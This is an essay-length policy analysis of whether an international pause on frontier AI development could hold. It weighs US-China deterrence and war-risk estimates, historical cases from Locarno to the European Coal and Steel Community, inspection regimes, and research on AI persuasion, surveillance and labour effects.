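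Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow down. The next round of talks was due in November, but on the 17th EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Although an agreed channel would fall far short of inspections in data centres, it could still help prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, and it would give negotiators somewhere to start.

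### What might be keeping the peace?

Of the proposed causes, **nuclear deterrence** applies most clearly to the United States and China. Neither could win a nuclear war without suffering losses it would find unacceptable. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. China's growing arsenal probably makes its leaders more confident that they could retaliate after an attack, which strengthens deterrence against all-out war. But it might also make them more willing to risk a limited war over Taiwan.

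The growth also makes arms control harder. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits when it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) describes three sets of contradictory goals. For example, if the United States builds enough weapons to deter both rivals together, each sees a force far larger than its own. New START's expiry has removed the last limits that might have reassured them.

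Advanced AI could weaken deterrence much more. Matolcsi imagines AI-designed drones the size of bees that cut the wires of every nuclear weapon a country has. A government that feared this might strike early or keep its weapons ready for immediate launch. A pause would help by postponing this problem, whatever happened in world politics in the meantime.

Countries that trade heavily have more to lose from fighting, but the statistical evidence that this prevents wars is weak. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines a study that linked wider trade ties to fewer military disputes. The effect disappeared when the analysis used wars instead of disputes. Wars are so rare that the method could easily miss a modest effect, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Trade ties between the United States and China are weakening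 in any case. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 22% in 2017 to about 13% in 2024, and both governments now use chips and rare earths as leverage against each other.

Established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, a pattern that political scientists call the democratic peace. One explanation is that voters suffer from war and can remove leaders who start a bad one. Another is that democracies expect each other to settle disputes by compromise and can learn each other's intentions from open debate.

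Sceptics of the democratic peace answer that there were few democracies before 1945, so wars between them would have been rare anyway, and that most later democracies were on the same side in the Cold War. Kosuke Imai and James Lo found in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the whole pattern. That is strong evidence, but it does not apply to the United States and China, because democracies fight autocracies fairly often. The recent decline in democracy also means the pattern covers fewer pairs of countries. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found in *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995) that countries in transition to democracy were more prone to war, so even a move towards democracy in China might be dangerous at first.

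**Norms against conquest.** Before 1945, victors routinely annexed territory. The United Nations Charter forbids this, and states have very rarely annexed entire states since. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) shows that seizures of small areas have continued. The norm has weakened since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. In January 2025 Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out using force to take Greenland. The norm offers little protection against a war over Taiwan, where the US and China are most likely to fight, because Beijing does not accept that taking the island would be conquest.

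Conflicts became less frequent after the Soviet Union collapsed, perhaps partly because no country could hope to defeat the United States. China's rise is ending that dominance. The political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a leading one, and twelve ended in war (*Destined for War*, 2017). Critics dispute his choice of cases, and most of the cases predate nuclear weapons. Still, this possible cause of peace is weakening between the United States and China, the two countries that would have to agree to a pause.

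Peace between the United States and China depends mostly on nuclear deterrence, along with fear of economic damage and some careful diplomacy. These may be enough to prevent war for a long time. But Matolcsi hopes for something very different, a friendship like the one between France and Germany, in which neither country needs to deter the other.

### How likely is a great-power war?

Published estimates vary a lot and measure different things. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance over a century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) cites a forecast from the website Metaculus of a 23% chance of another world war by 2050. When the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, surveyed several hundred strategists for a 2025 publication, about 40% expected a world war within ten years, which does not mean they put its probability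 at 40%.

The first two estimates are easier to compare with an AI pause if the yearly risk stays constant.

| Source of the estimate | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset's model | 3% | 11% | 43% |
| Metaculus forecast | 5% | 17% | 61% |

On either estimate, a five-year pause would probably pass without a world war, even if great-power relations did not improve. But to keep the total risk to 10% over a century-long pause, the yearly risk would have to average about 0.1%, a fifth of the rate in Clauset's model and a ninth of the rate in the Metaculus forecast. Matolcsi's long pause therefore depends on war becoming much less likely quite early in the pause.

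These numbers are rough. Clauset's model doesn't account for nuclear weapons, which could make a war of that size rarer and far deadlier than his data suggest. The Metaculus forecast dates from around the invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters may also have taken AI into account, so their estimate might not describe the risk under a pause.

### Two forecasts that failed

In 1857 the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars had been "becoming less frequent" for a very long time. He pointed out that Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years before the Crimean War, which had just ended. The First World War began less than sixty years later, and *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, uses the passage as a warning to believers in the long peace.

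The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the opposite mistake in a 1950 essay. He predicted that by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic population decline, or a single world government controlling all major weapons. He expected the quarrel between the Soviet Union and the West to continue until the Soviets had plenty of atomic bombs, and then to end in atomic war. The quarrel continued and the Soviets got their bombs, but by 2000 none of the three outcomes had occurred.

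Matolcsi thinks Russell's prediction was "not that bad". He puts the chance of either a nuclear war or something close to a world government by 2000 at about 50%. This estimate is hard to check, because a peaceful half-century was possible whether the risk was 50% or 5%. He thinks Russell's mistake was expecting military technology to keep accelerating. Instead, hydrogen bombs on missiles remained the ultimate weapon, nobody built a reliable defence against them, and politicians gradually accepted that a nuclear war could not be won. He expects AI to restart the acceleration and make Russell right after all.

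This explanation leaves out diplomacy. Missile defence stayed weak partly because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit it. Russell did not expect two hostile governments with a terrible weapon to find rules they could both accept. Buckle had seen a long peace but did not ask how far it depended on an agreement among governments that was already breaking down. Neither trend was a good guide to the future without an account of what sustained it, and a forecast that relations will improve during an AI pause needs such an account too.

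### Does history tend towards one power?

Matolcsi believes that history tends towards unipolarity in the long run. One of his examples is the Holy Roman Empire, which contained about 300 sovereign states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. About seven states occupy the same territory today, and almost all of them belong to both the European Union and NATO.

The number of states did fall, but the example is weaker than it looks. The 300 states were not fully sovereign, since they shared an emperor and imperial courts. Much of the consolidation came through Napoleon's conquests and Prussia's wars rather than the peaceful unification Matolcsi would prefer. The EU and NATO are voluntary bodies that members can leave, as Britain left the EU in 2020, and neither can overpower its members as his definition requires.

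Elsewhere, large states often split into smaller ones instead. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. The Soviet Union alone became fifteen countries. However, the number of countries is a poor measure of how concentrated power is, because one power could still dominate a world of 193 countries.

Other historical cases support him better. China's seven Warring States became one empire in 221 BC. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for weaker states to hold back a dominant one. So unipolarity is neither rare nor unnatural. But those systems were regional, and their dominant powers eventually declined.

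The long-run chance of a unipolar world depends as much on how long unipolarity lasts as on how likely it is to arise. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one power or coalition gains control of the world. If that control never ended, the chance of a unipolar world would be 39% after 50 years and 63% after 100, and would keep rising towards 100%. If, whenever a power or coalition gained control, there were a 2% chance each year of its control ending, the world would be unipolar only about a third of the time in the long run.

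Matolcsi expects permanent unipolarity mainly because of AI. He doubts that hostile countries could keep building more powerful systems without one country eventually gaining a decisive advantage, and he thinks AI surveillance could then prevent any challenge to it. This is a serious argument, but it depends very little on the history of the Holy Roman Empire. It also implies that a pause would delay unipolarity by holding back the technology that makes it likely. The United States and China would therefore probably still be rivals while they maintained the pause.

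## What does Europe's history since 1926 show?

France and Germany eventually became the kind of friends that Matolcsi hopes other rivals could be, but their relations didn't improve steadily. They were good in 1926 and dangerous again ten years later, and the two countries made a lasting peace only after the Allies had defeated and occupied Germany. If governments had paused a dangerous technology in 1926, they would have had to wait about thirty years for a clearly safer western Europe. A pause of ten or twenty years would have ended within a few years of the Second World War.

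### The hopes of 1926

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to make Germany pay reparations for the First World War. Less than three years later the foreign ministers Gustav Stresemann of Germany, Aristide Briand of France and Austen Chamberlain of Britain negotiated the Locarno treaties. Germany accepted its western borders, including the loss of Alsace-Lorraine. Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement. Chamberlain, who was usually stiff, celebrated by sending a senior official the message "Cock-a-doodle-do!" (Wilson 2025, *Locarno*).

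Relations between Germany and its western neighbours kept improving through 1926. Germany joined the League of Nations on 10 September with a permanent seat on its council. A week later Briand and Stresemann met privately at Thoiry, a French village near Geneva, and sketched a much larger bargain. Germany would help support the franc, and in return France would hand back the Saar coal region early and end the occupation of the Rhineland, according to Weimarer Republik's *September 1926*. At the end of the month steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar agreed to divide production among themselves.

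In October about 2,000 people went to Vienna for the first Pan-European Congress, organised by Richard von Coudenhove-Kalergi, an Austrian count who wanted a United States of Europe. In December Briand and Stresemann won the Nobel Peace Prize for Locarno. Chamberlain shared the delayed 1925 prize with Charles Dawes, the American who had led the work on a new reparations plan.

There were warning signs in the same year. Coups ended parliamentary government in Poland, Portugal and Lithuania. Germany had signed only weaker arbitration treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia, and Stresemann still hoped to move the Polish border. The Thoiry bargain was failing by December. The Evening Post's *FRANCE AND GERMANY* (1926) reported that French finances had recovered, so France no longer needed the money, and that even Briand admitted the work was largely wrecked.

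A week before the Nobel ceremony, the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army was secretly working with the Soviet Union to get around the limits on its weapons. The Allies nevertheless agreed that month to withdraw their arms inspectors from Germany.

### From Briand's plan to the European Union

In September 1929 Briand told the League that the peoples of Europe should have some kind of federal link. Stresemann supported closer economic ties and asked why Europe had no common coin or postage stamp. He died less than four weeks later, and Wall Street crashed three weeks after his death. The diarist Harry Kessler, quoted in the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *France mourns Stresemann's death*, found Paris grieving for Stresemann as if for a great French statesman, and feared that his death would make a dictatorship in Germany easier.

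Briand sent other governments a memorandum detailing his plan in May 1930. Fondation Saint-John Perse's *Preparation of Memorandum* credits most of it to the diplomat Alexis Leger, whose pen name was Saint-John Perse. In the memorandum, extracted in Ellopos' *A union, not a unity* (1930), Briand complained that the peace treaties had created more than 20,000 kilometres of new customs barriers. He wanted common European bodies within the League to reduce such divisions.

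No government rejected the idea behind Briand's plan, according to Social Europe's *When We Were True Europeans*. But agreeing required little of them, because the plan left each country's sovereignty intact. *Interwar Europeanism*, a study of the plan and the League commission that examined it, concludes that the plan was not truly federal, included no real integration and met fierce British opposition. The commission met six times without result.

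By then German politics had changed. The Nazis had won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, but they won 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932, when about a third of German workers had no job. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and announced Germany's departure from the League that October. In March 1936 he broke the Locarno treaties by sending troops into the Rhineland, and the other signatories only protested. The historian Tony Judt estimated in *Postwar* (2005) that the war Hitler began in 1939 killed about 36.5 million people in Europe.

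In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common authority, to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. The French parliament rejected a plan for a joint army in 1954, but the same six countries agreed on a common market in 1957. Other countries joined over the following decades, and the community became the European Union in 1993. It now has 27 members and about 450 million people, and no two members have fought a war against each other while belonging to it.

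### If a pause had begun in 1926

If the main powers had paused some dangerous technology in 1926 and European history had otherwise gone as it did, the Europe described in the table would have restarted it.

| Length of pause | Restart | Europe at the restart | Compared with 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1936 | Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini in power; the Rhineland remilitarised; civil war in Spain | Much worse |
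| 20 years | 1946 | Germany in ruins under four occupying armies; Stalin's forces across eastern Europe | Worse, though fascism had lost |
| 30 years | 1956 | Six democracies sharing a coal and steel market; Soviet tanks in Budapest | Better in the west, worse in much of the east |
| 50 years | 1976 | Nine countries in the European Community; Greece, Portugal and Spain leaving dictatorship behind; the Soviet bloc intact | Much better in the west, still worse in parts of the east |
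| 100 years | 2026 | An EU of 27 countries; Russia at war with Ukraine | Much better for most countries |

The case for waiting holds only for the last three dates, and even then it depends on where someone lived. Czechoslovakia was an independent democracy in 1926 and a Soviet satellite in both 1956 and 1976, so its people would have needed a pause of more than sixty years.

Matolcsi chose 1926 because it was a century ago, but it is an unlucky starting date for a short pause, and other dates give different answers. A ten-year pause starting in 1946 would have ended in a much safer western Europe. A five-year pause like Plan A's would have ended near the height of good feeling if it had begun in 1924, but with Hitler in office if it had begun in 1928. Few people in either year could have known what the next five years would bring.

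The longer pauses have a different problem, because they would have had to survive the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force and limited its army to 100,000 men. Germany secretly evaded those limits during the 1920s, and Hitler's government openly rejected them in 1935. If the paused technology had any military use, a pause that began in 1926 would probably have collapsed at about the same time, after nine years. Europe would then have had no pause left to extend or end in 1976 or 2026.

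A long pause benefits from good trends only if it also survives the worst government that comes to power along the way. For illustration, if each decade had a one-in-five chance of producing a major government willing and able to break the pause, the pause would have about a 51% chance of lasting thirty years and an 11% chance of lasting a hundred.

### The technology that did arrive

Nuclear fission, a dangerous technology, emerged during this period. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Nobody in 1926 could have written a treaty to pause fission, because physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932.

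Physicists tried to restrain themselves once they understood the danger. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany, asked colleagues abroad to keep their results on chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and by April German officials had begun to organise uranium research. The governments that would have had to agree on international restraint were by then months from war. Fear that Germany would get the bomb first then became the main reason Britain and the United States worked to build it.

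An accidental delay may have helped more than any agreement could have. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some atoms, but misread the result. The first atomic test came about six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission in 1938. If physicists had recognised fission in 1934 and governments had worked at the same pace, somebody might have had a bomb around the end of 1940, when Germany controlled most of western Europe, though peacetime work would probably have gone more slowly. The four-year delay made a great difference, even though the world got worse during it.

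Fission also shows a limit of the whole comparison, because the century that Matolcsi describes as progress was not one of technological restraint. Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the peace in Europe after 1945. If a pause had prevented them, the friendlier Europe of 1956 or 1976 might not have existed.

### Could the peace of the 1920s have lasted?

Many historians now think so, within limits. Patrick Cohrs, who teaches international history at the University of Florence, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Locarno Pact’s enduring legacy* that the Locarno system had no fatal flaw. It let the victors and the defeated bargain as equals, and it eased tension for several years. But it had only from 1925 to the autumn of 1929 to become established before the Depression, when every major power, above all the United States, put its own interests first.

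Zara Steiner reached a similar view in her history of the period. David Stevenson's review in the London Review of Books, *The Lights that Failed*, quotes her judgement that in the 1920s "more doors were opened than shut." Clavin (2005), also reviewing Steiner, explains that she saw 1929 to 1933 as the "hinge years" in which those doors closed. According to Central European University's *The Lights That Failed*, Steiner placed much of the blame on leaders who did not adapt to or fully understand the new order.

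She and Cohrs also agree that Europeans did not make this peace alone. Steiner (2007) wrote in her review of his work, *The Unfinished Peace after World War 1*, that the Locarno treaties could not have been concluded without American backing and the Dawes Plan, which had temporarily settled reparations. The American help was mostly private loans, which lenders could stop making whenever they chose.

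Sally Marks's *The Illusion of Peace* (1976) took a darker view, treating Locarno as a settlement with weak foundations. Some of the evidence supports her. Stevenson notes that Britain made no military plans to honour its guarantee, that German commanders were planning systematic rearmament from 1928, and that concessions strengthened German nationalists instead of satisfying them. Steiner herself found that domestic support for the détente was weakening before the crash.

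The peace might well have survived a milder slump, since the Nazis were a tiny party in 1928. But it could not withstand the depression that began four years after Locarno, so anyone planning an AI pause has to consider how much bad luck a good trend can survive.

Chamberlain himself had a long pause in mind. In a passage that Stevenson quotes, he said his real concern was the period around perhaps 1960 or 1970, when Germany would be strong again and might be tempted by war. He was right about the date but badly wrong about how Europe would get there. By 1970 West Germany was rich and well armed, and no serious politician in Bonn or Paris was considering war between the two countries.

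### What caused integration?

The best-known theories of integration explain it mostly by ordinary peacetime forces. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Karl Deutsch and colleagues studied how states form a "security community", whose members no longer expect to fight one another. They examined ten older cases, including Norway and Sweden, and emphasized compatible values, dense communication and governments that respond to one another's needs. They thought an outside military threat could help but was not essential.

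Ernst Haas described a process called spillover in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). For example, a common market in coal and steel works badly if countries charge different rail freight rates, so companies and trade unions press for common transport rules too. Over time they look to the joint institutions for help and have less reason to defend national control. Haas later conceded that he had underestimated leaders such as Charles de Gaulle, whose government boycotted Community meetings for about seven months in 1965–66.

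Alan Milward thought governments had been more deliberate. In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), he argued that they pooled only the powers they needed to offer their citizens jobs, welfare and secure farm incomes again. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik examined five major bargains between 1955 and 1991 and found that governments mainly pursued their countries' commercial interests, that the strongest got most of what they wanted, and that they created joint institutions to hold each other to these deals.

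Moravcsik's argument is persuasive for those years, but it starts in 1955, too late to explain how European integration began. By then the Coal and Steel Community already existed and West Germany was in NATO. The steel agreement of 1926 covered much of the same industry in several of the same countries, so comparing it with the Community helps show what changed.

| | Steel agreement, 1926 | Coal and Steel Community, 1951 treaty |
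|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Steel companies | Six governments |
| Who enforced it | A committee of producers | A public authority and a court |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Payments into a common fund | Fines that national courts had to enforce |
| Germany's alternative | Leave and produce more | Remain under Allied controls on the Ruhr |
| Outside protection | None | American troops and NATO |
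| What happened | Broke down in the Depression, revived in 1933, ended with the war | Lasted its full fifty-year term, to 2002 |

Europe had trade, business contacts and enthusiasm for unity in 1926, but they weren't enough. By 1951 Germany had lost a total war, the Allies had removed its government and tried some of its leaders, and West Germans were living under a new democratic constitution. Since 1949 an international authority had also controlled how the Ruhr's coal and steel were shared out. Schuman offered to replace the victors' control with joint control that applied equally to France, a choice Stresemann's Germany had never faced.

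American protection mattered at least as much. France could let German industry recover because American troops would stay in Germany, a commitment neither the United States nor Britain had been willing to make in the 1920s. The effect of American money is less certain. The Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion and required recipients to cooperate, but Milward argued that Europe was already recovering when the plan began.

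The Soviet threat made that American commitment possible. Stevenson argues that after 1918 the victors first coerced Germany and then conciliated it, but after 1945 they did both at once, because Stalin supplied the coercion while the West rebuilt West Germany and made it an ally. In his view, the new hostility between Washington and Moscow let France and Germany move past their own.

Integration therefore began mainly because of a catastrophe and the settlement that followed it. Its later growth owes much more to the everyday interests that Haas, Milward and Moravcsik describe. Spain and Sweden joined without first losing a war to the other members. The union also adopted a common currency and, in 2004, admitted eight formerly communist countries, both well after the Soviet Union dissolved. The older movement for European unity contributed too. Jean Monnet, who designed Schuman's plan, had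 been deputy head of the League's secretariat, and he insisted on an authority that could act without every government's consent.

### What if we had chosen a different region?

France and Germany are close to the most encouraging example one could choose, and East Asia is a less encouraging one. In 1926 Japan had elected party governments, accepted naval limits and belonged to the League of Nations. It seized Manchuria in 1931, began a full-scale war against China in 1937, and surrendered in 1945. The United States then occupied Japan, gave it aid and protected it, much as it did West Germany.

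Japan became a stable democracy and has not fought a war since. But its relations with China never became like those between France and Germany. Japan and China were on opposite sides of the Cold War for decades and signed a peace treaty only in 1978. They trade a great deal but have no alliance or common parliament, and they still dispute several small islands. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that an attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response, and China's government told its citizens to avoid travelling to Japan.

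Japan and South Korea are an even better comparison for testing slow trends. Both are rich democracies and American allies, and both fear North Korea, but they have built nothing like the EU. Part of the reason may be that the United States allied with each of them separately instead of placing them in a joint alliance. Their quarrels over Japan's colonial rule have also lasted much longer than most people would have hoped when the two countries restored relations in 1965.

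The century went worse for several of Russia's neighbours. In September 1926 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Lithuania, which it annexed in 1940. It invaded Finland in 1939, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, Russia seemed to be joining the European order, as Germany had in 1926. In 1994 it promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

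Even here, Finland and Lithuania are exceptions. Finland lost two wars to the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944 but has not fought it or Russia since. Lithuania regained its independence and is now a prosperous member of the EU and NATO. But those gains came largely from the Soviet collapse and Western protection, and did not depend on Russia becoming a friend.

These examples show that countries that start with similar hopes can, over a century, become friends, keep a wary peace or fight a major war. The examples don't give a reliable success rate, because choosing other pairs of countries would change it. The United States and China today look more like Japan and China, with heavy trade, a strong interest in avoiding war and an unresolved dispute over Taiwan.

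A few rivals have become friends without a catastrophe between them. Britain and the United States came close to a crisis over Venezuela's border in 1895, when America was overtaking Britain as an industrial power. Over the next twenty years Britain gave way in several disputes in the Americas, partly because it was more worried about Germany, and war between Britain and the United States became very hard to imagine. This is a hopeful precedent for a rising power and a leading one, but reconciliation was easier for these two because they shared a language and similar political institutions, and because Britain could retreat from the Western Hemisphere without endangering itself.

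### What could the United States and China copy?

**Joint control of a key industry** is the most promising idea. Advanced chips share some of the features that made coal and steel suitable for it. Military and civilian power both depend on them, and a few large plants produce most of the supply. The Coal and Steel Community's authority could demand information from companies, check it and fine those that lied. A joint body for AI could do the same for chip sales and data centres.

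West Germany accepted joint control of its coal and steel because it replaced one-sided control by the Allies. China is now similarly subject to one-sided American export controls on chips, and Washington could offer to relax them in return for monitoring that covered both countries equally. The offer would be weaker than Schuman's, because the Allies occupied the Ruhr, while China can develop its own chips. The two governments also could not pool the chip industry by themselves, because Taiwan makes most of the best chips and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

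**Inspection** could be copied too, though the 1920s mostly show what to avoid. Allied inspectors found serious German violations before Locarno, but the Allies withdrew the inspectors early in 1927 as relations improved, losing their best source of warning just before they needed it most. Argentina and Brazil offer a better model. They had competing nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and since 1991 a joint agency has sent inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities. Neither country had to defeat the other first. However, they had no bombs to give up, and both had recently replaced military rulers with civilian ones.

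**Repeated bargaining** gives governments a reason to keep their promises, because each will soon need something else from the other. The Locarno ministers met regularly at the League. *Locarno 1925*, a history by British Foreign Office historians, credits these meetings with easing French doubts about Germany but says they also created an illusion of reconciliation. The meetings relied heavily on Chamberlain, who left office in June 1929, Stresemann, who died that October, and Briand, who was dead by 1932.

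The later European institutions had permanent staff, a court and regular meetings that continued whoever was in power, which is partly why they survived de Gaulle's boycott. If the United States and China turned this year's summits into regular work by officials, that would probably do more for a pause than another warm meeting between Xi and Trump.

The main causes of Europe's success can't be reproduced between the United States and China. No country could occupy either one and rebuild its political system, and a war that made this possible would be worse than most of the dangers a pause is meant to prevent. The French could trust American troops to protect them if Germany became aggressive again, but no third power is strong enough to reassure both countries. France and West Germany were also both democracies by 1951, while China is not one today.

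The two countries lack a common enemy as obvious as the Soviet Union was to western Europe. Fear of losing control of AI might unite them instead, especially after a serious accident. But they might find it harder to agree on the source of the danger than western Europeans did, who could see Soviet tanks in East Germany. Each government might blame the other's laboratories for the accident and decide that it needed stronger AI of its own.

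## How would the world change during a pause?

Joint control of coal and steel changed the countries that accepted it, and a pause would change its members too. Inspections, accusations, enforcement and the AI already in use would all affect the trends in democracy and war. People would also remain exposed during the pause to every danger other than stronger AI. For a pause of about five years, even a modest reduction in AI risk would probably outweigh that exposure. A century-long pause would make sense only if the other dangers were quite small.

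### Would inspections build trust?

The Cold War offers a hopeful example. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and for thirteen years each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. In 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range weapons as well. But Mikhail Gorbachev had already decided to seek better relations, so the inspections may have been more a result of trust than a cause of it. The United States later accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019, eighteen years after the inspections had stopped.

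Accusations can also lead to war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active weapons programme by March 2003, when the United States invaded anyway. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding was at most a pretext. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

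Unlike Iraq and Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on a suspicious data centre less likely but far more dangerous. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, and no nuclear power has ever had to keep a promise like that.

AI may also be worse for trust than nuclear weapons. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 record of an online discussion, antra, a contributor at the AI group Anima Labs, argues that a country has to reveal a nuclear weapon to deter anyone with it, but can profit from AI that nobody else knows about. Suspicion could therefore persist even if inspectors found nothing. Inspectors might also learn military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this risk is why arms control is rare.

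Much depends on whether the parties can argue in private. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a commission to handle complaints about compliance, and it settled several before they became public quarrels. It failed to settle one of the most serious complaints, about a Soviet radar that Moscow did not admit was a violation until 1989. Even so, the two countries stayed within most of their nuclear limits during those years. A similar commission for AI would be cheap and could start work before a pause began.

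### What would existing AI keep changing?

People would keep finding new uses for existing models, such as political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The most persuasive methods also produced more false claims.

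That kind of training takes far less compute than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, so AI could become more persuasive throughout a pause. In Hause Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), conversations with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten. These people had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for an experiment, and a real campaign would find it much harder to hold their attention.

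Chatbots can also inform voters. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 13% of eligible British voters had used AI to look up political information in the week before the 2024 election. In their experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. So far, AI seems to help both voters who ask it questions and campaigns that want to mislead them.

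The evidence on surveillance is more worrying. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition systems after protests, and that these purchases reduced later protests. These systems don't need frontier models, so a pause would leave them in place and give governments years to install more. That weakens the hope that an autocracy would liberalize during a pause.

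Studies disagree about how AI has affected jobs so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both studies cover weaker models than those now in use, and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so much of the disruption from today's AI could arrive during a pause.

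*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains why lost jobs could matter for democracy. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed their work and taxes, and that need could fade as AI did more of the work. This is a long-run theory, and nobody has yet measured the effect. A pause would slow the process and give voters time to respond, for example by changing how governments raise taxes. But the process would continue if existing models could already do most office work, as they could under Plan A.

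Weapons would keep changing too. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operators, and the drones' software runs on small chips that a limit on frontier training would not restrict.

Models already in use might also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. A pause stops only the danger from training. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause therefore lowers the total risk only if it starts early, while the models in use are still fairly harmless. Plan A's pause would begin with AI at top-expert level, so the plan relies on six years of slower, more careful work to make those systems safe to use.

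### Who would gain ground?

How much of their lead the democracies kept during a pause would depend partly on its terms. If every developer had to stop where it was, China would stay several months behind. If the agreement instead let every developer reach the level of the best American model, Chinese companies could catch up, which would take about a year in Gan's main example. Plan A goes further and deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up.

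The lead in chips is larger but would also shrink over time. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, which only one Dutch company sells. People close to the project thought it might produce working chips by 2030. If that forecast is roughly right, China could enter Plan A's pause in 2035 with far better chips than it has now and leave it in 2040 with as many as it wanted. American export controls would then have lost most of their effect.

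This is a serious drawback for anyone who shares Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. However, the lead is only months long, and an agreed pause would at least prevent China from moving ahead.

The value of the lead also depends on who holds it. Checks on the American president have weakened quickly, and a president with sole control of superintelligence might be dangerous even if he was fairly elected. Parity could make such a monopoly less likely, but it would also make a pause harder to keep, as it does in Gan's model.

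### Could enforcement lead to tyranny?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the machinery needed to enforce a global pause "would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked at all, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at only 1–2%. Given those estimates, almost any enforced global pause looks too risky. Someone who put the AI risk at 20% and the tyranny risk at 2% would reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning.

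History somewhat supports a lower probability of tyranny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with a staff of about 500, has inspected military sites and private chemical plants around the world since 1997. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, without a world government. In reply to Belrose, David Manheim similarly noted that arms treaties often achieve something and have never produced a global dictatorship.

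In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly. He thinks treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or ignore them. He argued that many people dislike AI enough to support a ban but would turn against the ban once it interfered with their laptops. On this view, governments would abandon a pause long before it required total surveillance.

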